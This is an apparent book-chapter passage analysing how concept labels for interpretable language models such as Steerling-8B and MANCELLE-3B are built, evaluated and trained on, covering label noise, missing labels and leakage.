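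3. Mistral rates how well the tags in each cluster belong together, from 1 to 10. A cluster survives if the tags nearest its centre score at least 9, a random selection at least 8, and those farthest from the centre at least 7. About 17,000 clusters fail.
4. Mistral reads 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster and writes a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description.
5. A second embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, compares the names and descriptions. Another algorithm groups those that are nearly identical, and a language model writes a new name for each group. Two further rounds use progressively looser thresholds.

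This leaves about 33,606 concepts. The published total of 33,732 also includes about 126 labels that Madsen and colleagues listed by hand rather than deriving from clusters: roughly 80 tones, 38 references to demographic groups and eight "alignment-relevant" categories. They used a language model to choose which of these labels applied to each chunk.

This method is less likely than asking ChatGPT for a list to produce concepts that never occur in the data, like "Engaging podcasts" for a show review. But the vocabulary depends on the sample, and one with more fiction or more reviews would have produced different concepts. When Madsen and colleagues sorted the vocabulary by the Library of Congress's book classification, 38% fell under science and 15% under technology. They attribute this to the corpus rather than to any editorial choice, but giving mathematics and code as much room as web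 pages was also a choice.

The tagged chunks get their concept labels from their tags. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier account of the system, gives the example of a passage in which the Mesopotamian goddess Inanna has to choose between a farmer and the god Dumuzi.

| Tag | Concept |
|---|---|
| mesopotamian-mythology | Ancient Mesopotamian studies |
| character-conflicts | Interpersonal disputes |
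| god-relationships | Divine being classifications |
| goddess-suitors | Divine Feminine Figures |

The first two concepts fit the passage. "Divine being classifications" looks wrong for a story about courtship, although its description also covers interactions between divine beings. "Divine Feminine Figures" fits because Inanna appears in the passage, but it is an odd translation of a tag about her male suitors.

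A bad translation can mislabel many passages, because each distinct tag belongs to a single cluster and so always leads to the same concept. Monson and colleagues list "functions" among the most frequent tags, and it could refer to mathematics, computer programs or the organs of the body. The embedding model receives the tag without the text it came from. If "functions" were placed in a cluster about calculus, every chunk with that tag would get a calculus label, including those about Python. A neuron trained on these labels would learn the repeated error, whereas it could partly average out the scattered errors of a judge reading each text.

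### An annotator for the rest of the corpus

The 44 million tagged chunks are about 0.4% of the corpus. To label the rest, Madsen and colleagues trained an *annotator*, a much smaller model that predicts concepts directly from a chunk. They trained it on 2.3 million of the tagged chunks, chosen so that rare concepts would have more examples, and kept another 597,000 for testing.

The annotator is built on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which turns a chunk $x$ into a vector $e(x)$ of 1,024 numbers. Its score for concept $c$ is

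$$s_c(x) = e(x)\cdot v_c ,$$

where $v_c$ is a vector that the annotator learns for that concept. A chunk receives the concepts whose scores pass a threshold, up to a maximum number. The hand-listed labels for tone, demographic groups and alignment have separate linear classifiers.

The formula is like that of ACS, but $v_c$ is learned rather than set to the embedding of the concept's name, so training can move it towards chunks that have the label, whatever words they contain. Madsen and colleagues kept the dot product because simple matching against concept embeddings had already worked surprisingly well for common concepts, but rare concepts needed a learned vector.

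The annotator is trained on concepts that chunks inherited from tags, so it can reproduce Mistral's omissions and mistakes from the clustering, and add errors of its own. Steerling-8B is trained on the annotator's predictions as labels.

### How well the labels fit the text

Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate samples of labels from each stage on the five-point scale described earlier, where 1 means the concept is absent from the text and 5 means it is central.

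| Labels | Pairs of label and chunk rated | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 |
| Concepts inherited from tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 |
| Concepts predicted by the annotator | 4.93 million | 2.94 |

Madsen and colleagues count a rating of 2 or more as a success, and 97.5% of the tags and 98.0% of the inherited concepts pass. This standard is lenient, since the judge's instructions define 2 as "weakly present/tangentially related", which includes a surface-level mention. The tags are meant to capture minor details as well as main topics, so a low pass mark makes sense for collecting them. It is a doubtful standard for training a neuron because, like similarity scores, it accepts texts that are only related to a concept.

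The annotator's rating of 2.94 matters most because the annotator labels the whole corpus. It is just below the score for "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues report that 95.5% of chunks have an average rating of at least 2 for these predictions, but a chunk with one central concept and three absent ones would also average 2.

Per-concept averages are higher, at around 3.3. They weight rare and common concepts equally, so the difference suggests that the concepts the annotator predicts most often fit least well. Monson and colleagues reported higher scores in 2025, mostly between 3.5 and 4.3, but they rated chunks from the annotator's training data. The newer figures come from chunks outside that data.

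The judge is also a concern because it is the same Mistral model that wrote the tags and named the concepts. If Mistral mislabeled a passage when tagging it, it may make the same mistake when rating the tag. People who rated tags and concepts for samples of 50 chunks gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral did, which is some reassurance that its scores aren't too high. But people didn't rate the annotator's predictions, which have the lowest scores.

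A baseline would make 2.94 easier to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' surveys, crowd workers gave even random texts an average of about 3 out of 5. Atlas's judge may be stricter, but there is no evidence of how it would rate a concept that the annotator had considered and rejected. Having the judge rate some of these rejected concepts, especially close neighbours of the predicted ones, would show how much the annotator's choices add.

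### What people made of the names

Mistral could give a convincing name to a cluster with no real meaning. To test for this, Madsen and colleagues ran a study with people, who judged concepts from lists of their characteristic words. They ranked words by *lift*,

$$\mathrm{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w\mid c)}{P(w)} ,$$

which is how much more common word $w$ is in chunks labelled with concept $c$ than in chunks generally.

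In the first part, nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts, without Atlas's names. Each person named the lists they were given and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Raters found a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses (a rating of 4 or 5), were borderline in 27% and found mostly noise in 17%. The 55% is not an estimate for the whole vocabulary, because the sample had ten concepts from each of the nine largest branches of the classification and ten from all the others, which made science 10% of the sample rather than 38%.

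In the second part, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where the names came from.

| Name | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Names written by people in the first part | 3.50 |
| Name of a concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Name of a concept nearby in the classification | 2.08 |

The wrong names scored much lower, so the raters were not accepting any plausible phrase. Atlas's names also beat the human ones. Mistral had some help, since it had 50 to 100 tags for each original cluster to work from while the people had only the word list, and some of the concepts were technical. It may also write neater phrases than people do. But raters judged every name against the word list, which should have favoured the people. Mistral therefore seems to name clusters at least as well as non-specialists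 do.

The study doesn't test whether the labels are on the right chunks, because a concept's word list can look the same even when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose that half of all chunks about orbital mechanics contain the word "orbit", compared with 0.5% of chunks in general. If every chunk labelled "Orbital mechanics" is about that subject, the lift of "orbit" is 100. If 40% of the labelled chunks are about a mixture of other things, the lift falls to about 60. The lifts of "perihelion" and "eccentricity" fall by about the same proportion, so the same words stay at the top of the list, and raters would find the concept just as recognisable and its name just as apt. Madsen and colleagues say that the study validates the naming and that some uses will need further audits.

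An audit like the one suggested for similarity scores would show people the chunks themselves, but checking many of Atlas's scientific concepts would require specialists, who charge more than crowd workers.

Outsiders can run such an audit on a public dataset made with a later version of the system. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) describes labels for 95 million chunks of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The vocabulary has 16,790 concepts, and a chunk has 14.73 labels on average, nearly half of them for tone. The notes published with the data, *FineWeb Atlas (v0)* (Monson, 2026), list label noise as a known problem, especially for rarer concepts.

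The most common labels pose a different problem because they give a neuron few examples of text without the concept. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of chunks and "Informational" to 79.82%. A "matter-of-fact" neuron that activated on every chunk would match its labels about five times out of six. The labels may well be true, since educational web pages tend to be matter-of-fact.

### Labels taken from another model's activations

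Atlas starts with written descriptions and uses them to train neurons. Another approach is to start with the activations of an existing language model and add descriptions afterwards.

The usual tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In one common version,

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(E h), \qquad \hat{h} = D z ,$$

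where $h$ is the hidden state, $E$ and $D$ are learned matrices, and TopK keeps the $K$ largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ as close as possible to $h$. Each position in the list $z$ is a *feature*. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them come to respond to one recognisable thing, such as web addresses. Nobody decides in advance what a feature will represent. People or language models work it out later from the texts that activate it most.

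An SAE can supply labels without annotators or a list of concepts. It also gives a value for every feature at every token, whereas Atlas gives one set of labels per chunk.

Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, used such labels to train language models from scratch. Their method, CoCoMix, runs each text through GPT-2, a small older model, and an SAE trained on GPT-2's activations. At each token, it picks the SAE features that most influence GPT-2's next-token prediction, and the new model learns to predict those features. CoCoMix then compresses these predictions and feeds them back into the new model's hidden states. A model with 1.38 billion parameters, compared with GPT-2's 124 million, matched one trained the ordinary way while using 21.5% fewer tokens, although each token took more computation.

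These labels carry useful information, but they record what helps to predict the next word. A feature may be active because a passage is sarcastic and still get no label at a token where sarcasm doesn't affect the next word. Tack and colleagues found that choosing features by influence worked better than choosing them by activation. That makes sense for their purpose of learning from less text, but it would leave gaps in the labels for a neuron meant to detect sarcasm. They also show that strengthening a feature for site addresses made the model complete a sentence about buying tickets with "Ticketmaster.com", but they give only examples of such steering, with no success rate.

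Madsen and colleagues considered using SAE features for Steerling-8B but rejected them, partly because SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points find different features. This is a serious problem for understanding how the original model works, but it matters less for labels, which only have to mark the same property consistently across texts. Another run of Atlas would also produce a somewhat different vocabulary, because the results of k-means depend on where its cluster centres start. The other objection to SAE features, that a feature need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, is harder to answer.

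### From 65,536 features to 844 units

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how many features this second objection affects. They trained MANCELLE-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, using a published SAE with 65,536 features for Google's Gemma 3 4B. They divided pages from FineWeb-Edu into 128-token segments and counted a feature as active in a segment if it activated at any token. On average, more than a thousand features were active in each segment, and many were redundant or impossible to interpret.

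Castillo and colleagues first removed features that were extremely rare or active in more than half of all segments. They also had a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read descriptions and examples of each feature and reject inconsistent features. This left 16,261 features, about a quarter. The researchers checked 150 features themselves and agreed with the model on about 80%, but two judges who each kept a quarter of the features at random would agree on about 62%.

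Many of the published descriptions were empty or wrong, so Castillo and colleagues generated new ones from examples. They then clustered the features by the embeddings of these descriptions, first merging near-synonyms and then grouping related clusters, which left 1,714 clusters. A typical segment still had 423 active clusters, most of them generic. Finally, they chose the clusters that best covered the corpus while keeping the number active in a segment to about 100. The final vocabulary has 844 units, which combine 7,208 of the original features.

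The labels come from Gemma's activations, but choosing which to keep and how to group them required a language model, written descriptions and sentence embeddings, much as in Atlas. The groups can also be loose, since a unit counts as active whenever any of its features is. Half the units have five features or fewer, but the largest has 176.

MANCELLE receives these labels as input, whereas each concept neuron in Steerling-8B learns to produce its label. During training, a separate part of the network reads some of the units that are active in the coming segment and some that are inactive, and the rest of the model uses this information to predict the text. Castillo and colleagues also swapped the continuations at 15% of the boundaries between segments. At those boundaries, the preceding text gives little hint of what comes next, so the model has to rely on the units. When generating text,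 MANCELLE predicts the units for each new segment itself, and a user can override them.

### Steering with the units

Castillo and colleagues tested this on 100 concepts held out of training. For each concept, they took 144 example texts, half with the concept and half without, and computed how much more active each unit was in the texts with the concept. They used the resulting 844 numbers, one per unit, as the steering target. GPT-5.6 Luna rated the model's answers to ten instructions per concept from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction, and fluency. Without steering, the concept score was 0.27.

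| Model | How the user specifies the concept | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B | target computed from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| MANCELLE-3B | description, with learned correction | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| MANCELLE-3B | description only | 1.10 | 1.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
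| Pythia-2.8B, also fine-tuned on steered replies | prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |

The units work as controls. MANCELLE steers far more strongly than the first version of Pythia, an open model of similar size, and about as strongly as Qwen, which was trained on far more text and produces more fluent text. But the second version of Pythia does better still without any SAE labels. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned it on the same kind of steered replies they had used for MANCELLE, with the concept written into the prompt. They point out that the comparison favours Pythia, which receives concepts in the same form in training and testing. They also designed MANCELLE's separate input mainly to withstand adversarial prompts, which this test doesn't include. For ordinary steering, though, the comparison gives no evidence that labels from activations work better than a description in words.

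The two rows with descriptions test whether a user can do without the example texts. Castillo and colleagues embedded a one-sentence description of the concept and compared it with each unit's description, much as ACS compares a text with a concept's name. This also gives a list of 844 numbers, but its cosine similarity to the target computed from examples was only 0.03, which is about as far from zero as is typical for two unrelated lists of that length. They then trained a small correction on other concepts, which raised the similarity to 0.41.

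By this measure, the units whose descriptions resemble a concept are not the ones that activate on texts about it. Steering with the uncorrected match still worked nearly as well, at 1.10 compared with 1.14, and the main drawback was some loss of fluency. This result weakens the case for distrusting labels chosen by matching descriptions.

One possible explanation is that MANCELLE uses only the units at the two ends of the list, at most 48 strongly positive and 48 strongly negative ones, while the similarity depends on all 844. A match that gets a dozen important units right and the rest wrong could steer well and still have a low similarity. The target may also be flawed. It comes from texts that a language model wrote to illustrate each concept, so it probably includes units for the style of those texts as well as for the concept. Asking people which units fit a sample of segments would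 help to distinguish these explanations. It would also test whether segments have the right labels, which Castillo and colleagues did not test in their review of 150 features because they were judging whether the features were consistent.

Labelling from activations also takes a lot of computation, because Gemma has to process every segment and is larger than MANCELLE. Labelling took only 5–10% of the total computation because MANCELLE trained on the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computation as the pretraining. Atlas's annotator has about a seventh as many parameters as Gemma, so it should need much less computation to label a large corpus once the tagging and clustering are done.

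Steerling-8B and MANCELLE differ in too many ways for their results to show which source gives better labels. A direct comparison would require training the same model twice, once with labels from each source. The data for a small version already exist. The public Atlas dataset covers 10.2 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, and Castillo and colleagues trained a smaller MANCELLE on 9.8 billion tokens from the same collection.

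## Labels that are incomplete and cover a whole passage

A concept neuron outputs a value at every token, so an ideal label would show whether each token carries each concept. But labels from Atlas, which turns a language model's tags into concepts, are *positive-only*, meaning they record only concepts found in a chunk. A concept that isn't recorded may still be present. The labels also cover the whole chunk, about 150 tokens of web text, without showing which tokens carry the concept.

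Suppose a chunk of a restaurant review has sentences about the lobster, the bill and the parking, but the tagging model doesn't give it a "parking" label. The chunk does get a "prices" label, but the label doesn't show which sentence is about the bill.

### Learning without negatives

Training on such labels is called learning from positive and unlabelled examples, or *PU learning*. Apart from labelling mistakes, the labelled chunks all contain the concept, but so do some of the unlabelled ones. Ordinary cross-entropy treats every unlabelled chunk as negative. If 20 chunks discuss parking, only ten of them are labelled, and the model can't tell the 20 apart, the loss is lowest when the model gives each a probability of 0.5.

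Missing labels also distort testing. A model that picks out exactly those 20 chunks has made no mistakes, but only ten of them are labeled, so its measured precision is 50%. Madsen and colleagues therefore use precision only to compare training runs of their annotator, the small model that labels most of the corpus, and rely on ratings by a language model to judge its quality. Even that comparison could be misleading, because an annotator that learned to copy the tagging model's omissions would score higher. Measured recall is distorted less if the omissions are random. But if the tagging model tends to skip passing mentions, measured recall will be too high, because the test leaves out the harder cases.

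The annotator's training combines two losses. The first is a *masked cross-entropy*, which counts only the concepts that a chunk has labels for. If $P$ is the set of those concepts and $p_c$ is the annotator's probability for concept $c$, it amounts to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{c\in P}\log p_c .$$

This loss would be useless on its own because an annotator could reduce it to zero by predicting every concept for every chunk. CB-pLM, the protein model, also skips missing values, but its recorded values include both low and high ones, so predicting a high value everywhere would not reduce its loss to zero.

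The second loss, a *non-negative PU loss*, supplies the missing downward pressure. For one concept, its usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PU}} = \pi R_{+} + \max\left(0,\; R_{\text{all}} - \pi R_{-}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all chunks that really contain the concept. $R_{+}$ is the average of $-\log p$ over the labelled chunks, and $R_{-}$ is the average of $-\log(1-p)$ over the same chunks. $R_{\text{all}}$ is the average of $-\log(1-p)$ over all chunks, so it penalises the annotator for predicting the concept anywhere, including where it is right to do so. Subtracting $\pi R_{-}$ removes an estimate of the undeserved part of that penalty.

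In the parking example, $\pi$ is 0.02 and the ten labelled chunks represent all 20. The subtraction cancels the penalty on those 20, and the best prediction for them rises from 0.5 to 1. Taking the maximum with zero stops an annotator that has memorised the labelled chunks from pushing the second part of the loss far below zero.

This correction needs an estimate of $\pi$ for each of more than 33,000 concepts. It also assumes that the labelled chunks are typical of all the chunks that contain the concept. If the tagging model tags parking only when a chunk is mainly about it, the labelled chunks don't represent those that mention parking in passing, and the annotator will still learn to reject such mentions. Madsen and colleagues suspect that positive-only training partly explains why the annotator's labels got lower ratings than the original tags. They mention the limit on how many concepts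 the annotator may predict for one chunk as another possible cause.

### Steerling-8B's concept module

Steerling-8B, which gets its labels from the annotator, is a *diffusion language model*. Training hides some of the tokens behind a mask and the model learns to fill them in, much as CB-pLM does with amino acids. At each position, the body of the network computes a hidden state $h$ of 4,096 numbers, which the concept module splits into three parts:

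$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_{i=1}^{33{,}732} k_i K_i .$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of concept neuron $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is a vector the model learns for that concept. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a similar sum over the 101,196 units of the unsupervised channel, which have no assigned concepts. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, every token's logit is an exact sum of contributions from individual concepts, unsupervised units and the residual.

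The three parts add up to $h$ whatever the neurons output, so the model could leave everything in the residual. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop some of the residual during training. Removing all of it hurt performance too much. In a 1.5-billion-parameter test model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it.

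In the finished base model, the concept module contributes about 88% of the total size of the logit contributions, and the residual contributes the rest. But the 88% includes the unsupervised units, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from named concepts.

Two losses control what the concept neurons and the unsupervised channel each represent. The *reconstruction loss* trains the unsupervised units to reproduce what is left of $h$ after subtracting the vectors of the chunk's labelled concepts. The *independence loss* penalises linear correlation between $\hat{k}$ and $\hat{u}$.

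A missing label interferes with this division. If the review chunk has no "parking" label, the parking vector is not subtracted, and the reconstruction loss trains the unsupervised units to encode whatever $h$ contains about parking. The independence loss discourages this, but only where the parking neuron also activates. If a user later switches that neuron off, the model may still write about parking.

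### From 150 tokens to one label

To compare token activations with a chunk label, training has to combine them into one number. In a description of the design published before the full model, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, treat each activation as an independent chance that the concept is present at that token. The probability that it appears at least once in the chunk is then

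$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t\in\text{chunk}} (1-k_{c,t}) ,$$

where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$.

Suppose a "prices" neuron outputs 0.01 at each of 150 tokens. The chunk's probability is $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or about 0.78. A neuron that outputs 0.78 at the word "overpriced" and zero everywhere else gives the same probability. If the chunk has the label, both neurons have a loss of about 0.25, so the label can't distinguish a neuron that locates the complaint from one that activates faintly throughout the passage.

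Training may still sharpen the activations somewhat. In a labelled chunk, training pushes up the input to each token's activation in proportion to the activation itself, so a token at 0.02 gets twice the push of a token at 0.01, and a small early lead can grow. However, the rule does not ensure that the leading token is the one that carries the concept.

Chunks that count as lacking the concept are more informative, because they lack it at every token. An activation of 0.01 throughout such a chunk gives a loss of about 1.5, six times the loss on the labelled chunk. A neuron with faint activations therefore has to learn which chunks are about prices. It can do that without learning which tokens contain the complaint, since each token's hidden state also reflects the text around it.

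Madsen and colleagues changed the rule for Steerling-8B so that the product runs only over the masked tokens, which seems to favour diffuse neurons. Suppose half of the chunk's tokens are masked and "overpriced" is not one of them. The label still marks the concept as present, but the precise neuron contributes nothing to the product, so its chunk probability is zero and its loss is enormous. The diffuse neuron still reaches 0.53, with a loss of 0.64. This should matter little for a topic such as orbital mechanics, which affects words throughout a passage, and more for an opinion expressed in a single clause.

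The published detection results cannot show whether this happened. Ismail and colleagues found that detection accuracy stayed about the same across model sizes, but they measured it on whole segments, where a diffuse neuron can score as well as a precise one. A direct test would be to have people mark the words that express a concept in a few hundred chunks, then measure how much of the neuron's activation falls on those words.

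Some token-level labels do exist. Madsen and colleagues prepared about 400 million tokens labeled individually with concepts for mid-training, a shorter run of 150 billion tokens after the main pretraining. To prepare the model for steering, they used four short phases in which they added a concept's vector to the hidden states at the tokens with that concept and trained the concept's neuron to activate there. They switched off the ordinary concept loss during these phases, so this training mainly taught neurons to respond to an added vector and may have done little to help them find a concept in ordinary text.

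### "Unknown" concepts that count as absent

Ismail and colleagues say that a concept without a label is "unknown" rather than "negative". Yet they then describe the concept loss as a standard binary cross-entropy, and the formula that Madsen and colleagues give for Steerling-8B agrees with that description. For a single concept $c$, it comes to

$$\text{loss}_c=\begin{cases} -\log k_c^{\text{chunk}} & \text{if the chunk has the label,}\\ -\log\left(1-k_c^{\text{chunk}}\right) & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

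The concept loss is the average of these values over all the concepts. The second line treats an unlabelled concept as absent by penalising any activation of it. The formula contains neither the mask nor the PU correction used for the annotator. The actual training run may have included one of them, but we can't check because the software that Guide Labs released for running Steerling-8B has no training code.

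If training used this formula, each neuron learned to predict whether the annotator would apply a label, which can differ from whether the concept is present. Suppose the annotator labels 60% of the chunks that discuss parking and misses the others at random. The best chunk probability for a passage plainly about parking is then 0.6. That error is fairly harmless, because passages about parking still score higher than others and a lower threshold would recover them. Systematic omissions are more harmful. If the annotator always misses parking when a review mentions it in passing, the neuron learns to stay off in those cases, and changing the threshold won't recover them.

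The formula has a reasonable defence. Unlike the tagging model, the annotator computes a score for every concept, so a missing label usually means that the concept scored low. The exceptions are concepts that passed the threshold but were cut by the limit on labels per chunk. The penalty on unlabelled concepts also keeps activations down, and simply removing it would encourage every neuron to activate everywhere. One alternative would be to use the annotator's own PU loss. Another would be to have a language model check some of the high-scoring unlabelled concepts and use only the confirmed absences as negatives.

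The same penalty makes the reported concept loss hard to interpret. Steerling-8B's loss on held-out text is 0.002, but nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are unlabelled in any given chunk, so a model can get a low loss without using the text. If a chunk has about 15 labels, as in the public Atlas dataset, predicting the same small probability for every concept would give a loss of only about 0.004. Predicting each concept's overall frequency would give an even lower loss. The reported loss needs to be compared with that second baseline before it can count as evidence of good detection.

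### Feeding the labels to the output layer

The token loss can cause leakage, as in the "sport" neuron that activates more strongly for tennis than for football. *Teacher forcing* reduces this risk. With some probability, the output layer receives the chunk's labels during training instead of the neurons' activations. The "sport" label is 1 for both tennis and football, so when the label is used, encoding the difference in the neuron cannot lower the token loss. Teacher forcing also trains the output layer to use each concept's vector in passages labeled with that concept.

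Koh and colleagues had trained the output layer of image classifiers only on true concept labels. Madsen and colleagues decided against this because a model that had never used its own concept predictions would be unprepared for generating text, when no labels are available. They used labels all the time at the start of pretraining, reduced the share to one half by the midpoint, and kept it there.

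They chose one half after comparing it with zero in the 1.5-billion-parameter test model. For each concept, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens most promoted by the concept's vector matched the concept's name. The average rating rose to about 3.7 when the share stayed at one half, but stalled near 2.6 when the share fell to zero early in training. General language ability was about the same either way.

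This is good evidence that teacher forcing helps concept vectors keep their intended meaning. It is only indirect evidence about leakage, because a vector can promote the right words while its neuron's activation carries extra information. A more direct measure of leakage, based on Parisini and colleagues' definition, would compare how well the activations and the true labels predict other properties of the text.

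During mid-training, the label share fell from one half to zero, so by the end the model relied entirely on its own predictions, as it must when generating. The rating went from 3.73 to 3.77 this time, instead of collapsing. Results were similar for the smaller models in the scaling experiments when their label share went to zero in the final phase. Labels therefore seem to matter most while the vectors are forming. But removing them also removes the protection against leakage, and none of the four interpretability measures that Madsen and colleagues report would detect a neuron that began to encode extra details after that.

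### Entanglement late in training

Steerling-8B's independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of pretraining, then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. The concept neurons and the unsupervised channel had begun to carry overlapping information. Nothing similar had appeared in the small test models.

Madsen and colleagues blame two changes in the training schedule. The average share of masked tokens was increasing from 20% towards 80%, which left the model with little context, and teacher forcing had declined for both the concept neurons and the unsupervised units. (The unsupervised units have no labels, so teacher forcing replaces their output with what remains of $h$ after subtracting the labelled concepts.) The explanation is plausible, but it rests on the timing of several changes in a single run. Teacher forcing for the concept neurons had already reached its minimum at the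 midpoint, well before the rise, so the heavier masking and the continuing decline in teacher forcing for the unsupervised units seem more likely causes. Repeating the last third of training with only one of these changes would help separate their effects.

For mid-training, Madsen and colleagues replaced the masking schedule with one that hides about half the tokens on average. They also extended the independence loss to the residual, which the original loss no longer affected once the model relied on its own predictions. The loss fell from 1.91 at the end of pretraining to 1.55. It then rose to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions, although they kept the same penalty. They suggest that concepts are harder to predict in a dialogue because an answer may involve quite different concepts from the question.

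## How wrong labels change the neurons

Labels can be incorrect as well as missing. An annotator may occasionally click the wrong button, or a similarity score may rate "not overpriced" as a complaint every time. The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the harm they do, because a neuron can learn the right concept despite some kinds of error but will learn to reproduce others.

### Random errors, systematic errors and omissions

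A *random error* has nothing to do with what the text contains. Suppose an annotator flips each yes-or-no label with probability $\gamma$. If the correct labels would train a neuron to give a text the probability $p$, the flipped labels train it towards

$$p' = (1-\gamma)\,p + \gamma\,(1-p) .$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the average target for a clear complaint about prices falls from 1 to 0.9, and the average target for a review that never mentions prices rises from 0 to 0.1. Complaints still score highest, and a cut-off of 0.5 still separates the two groups. Given enough examples, random errors below 50% move the neuron's output closer to 0.5 without changing what it detects.

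A *systematic error* recurs in texts that share some feature, so the neuron learns the error, like the "sport" neuron that detects stadiums. If every review containing "not overpriced" has the label "overpriced", training on more of these reviews makes the neuron more consistent at detecting "not overpriced" as "overpriced".

An *omission* can behave like either, depending on whether the labeller misses the concept at random or always in the same kind of text.

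### Random flips in image classifiers

Most experiments on wrong concept labels use random errors and image classifiers. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park and colleagues used CUB, the collection of bird photographs on which Koh and colleagues had trained their classifiers. They randomly and independently flipped the 112 yes-or-no concept labels, trained the concept neurons and the final layer separately, and tested the model on correctly labelled photographs.

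| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) | Species accuracy after correcting every concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 96.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 |
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 89.4 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 53.1 |

Flipping the first 10% of labels lowered species accuracy by 16.6 points, though concept accuracy fell by less than three points. Small drops in concept accuracy add up because each species prediction uses all 112 concepts. At 96.5% concept accuracy, about four concepts are wrong in a typical photograph, and at 85.4%, about 16 are wrong. Wrong species labels mattered far less, since flipping only the concept labels did nearly as much damage as corrupting both.

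Park and colleagues also used a concept alignment score, which measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts. The score fell from 84.3 with clean labels to 58.4 with 40% of the labels flipped.

In the last column, a person sets every concept to its true value at test time. This almost always gives the right species after training on clean labels, but only about half the time after training with 40% flips. The final layer must therefore have learned the wrong relationship between concepts and species, which correcting the neurons by hand would not fix.

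Some of this damage probably occurs because CUB is small, with about 30 training photographs per species. If 40% of the labels flip, there is about a 10% chance that most of a species' 30 labels for a given concept will be wrong. With 1,000 photographs per species, that would almost never happen. The results for AwA2, a dataset with 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, fit this explanation. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered accuracy by 9.4 points on AwA2, compared with 51 on CUB. However, the datasets differ in other ways too, and flipping 40% still cut AwA2 accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%. Even so, random errors might do much less damage in a text corpus with thousands of examples of each concept than they did in CUB.

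### Why rare concepts suffer most

The damage was very uneven. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these *susceptible*. When 40% of the labels were flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. Some gap is expected because the group was chosen for its losses, but that doesn't explain one this large. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were also all susceptible.

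Park and colleagues suggest that susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, and that noise makes rare concepts harder to learn. Rarity seems the likelier cause of the worst failures. An accuracy of 39.6% on a yes-or-no question is worse than guessing, which could happen if the classifier predicted the usual answer, "absent", for concepts the bird had.

The arithmetic for a rare concept is discouraging. Take 100,000 texts, of which 1% contain the concept, and flip 10% of the labels. Of the 1,000 texts with the concept, 900 keep a positive label. Of the 99,000 without it, 9,900 gain one. The share of positive labels that are right is therefore

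$$\frac{0.01\times 0.9}{0.01\times 0.9 + 0.99\times 0.1} \approx 8.3\% .$$

The neuron could still learn the concept, because texts that contain it are nine times as likely to have the label as texts that don't. But it would have to learn what 900 of the 10,800 positives have in common. In a sample of 1,000 texts, only nine of the 108 positives would be correct, and unrelated features could easily match the labels just as well by chance.

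Real labellers don't make errors like this when the vocabulary is large. If 10% of the labels for Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts flipped, every chunk would gain about 3,400 false concepts. An error rate for a rare concept is therefore of little use unless false positives and misses are counted separately. If 1% of texts have a concept and the labeller misses a tenth of them, it can wrongly mark only about one in 1,000 of the other texts while keeping 90% of its positive labels right. If only one text in 10,000 has the concept, that limit falls to about one in 100,000.

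### Damage that accuracy does not reveal

When Park and colleagues trained the concept neurons and the final layer together, wrong labels reduced classification accuracy much less, but the concept neurons were inaccurate. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy at naming the animal in AwA2 fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, while concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%, not far above guessing. On CUB, the same training gave 50.1% species accuracy instead of 4.0%, but 57.3% concept accuracy instead of 85.4%.

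This looks like leakage, where the loss on the final task trains the neurons to carry whatever information identifies the animal. The same could happen in Sun and colleagues' generator and in Steerling-8B, so a low token loss doesn't show that the labels were good.

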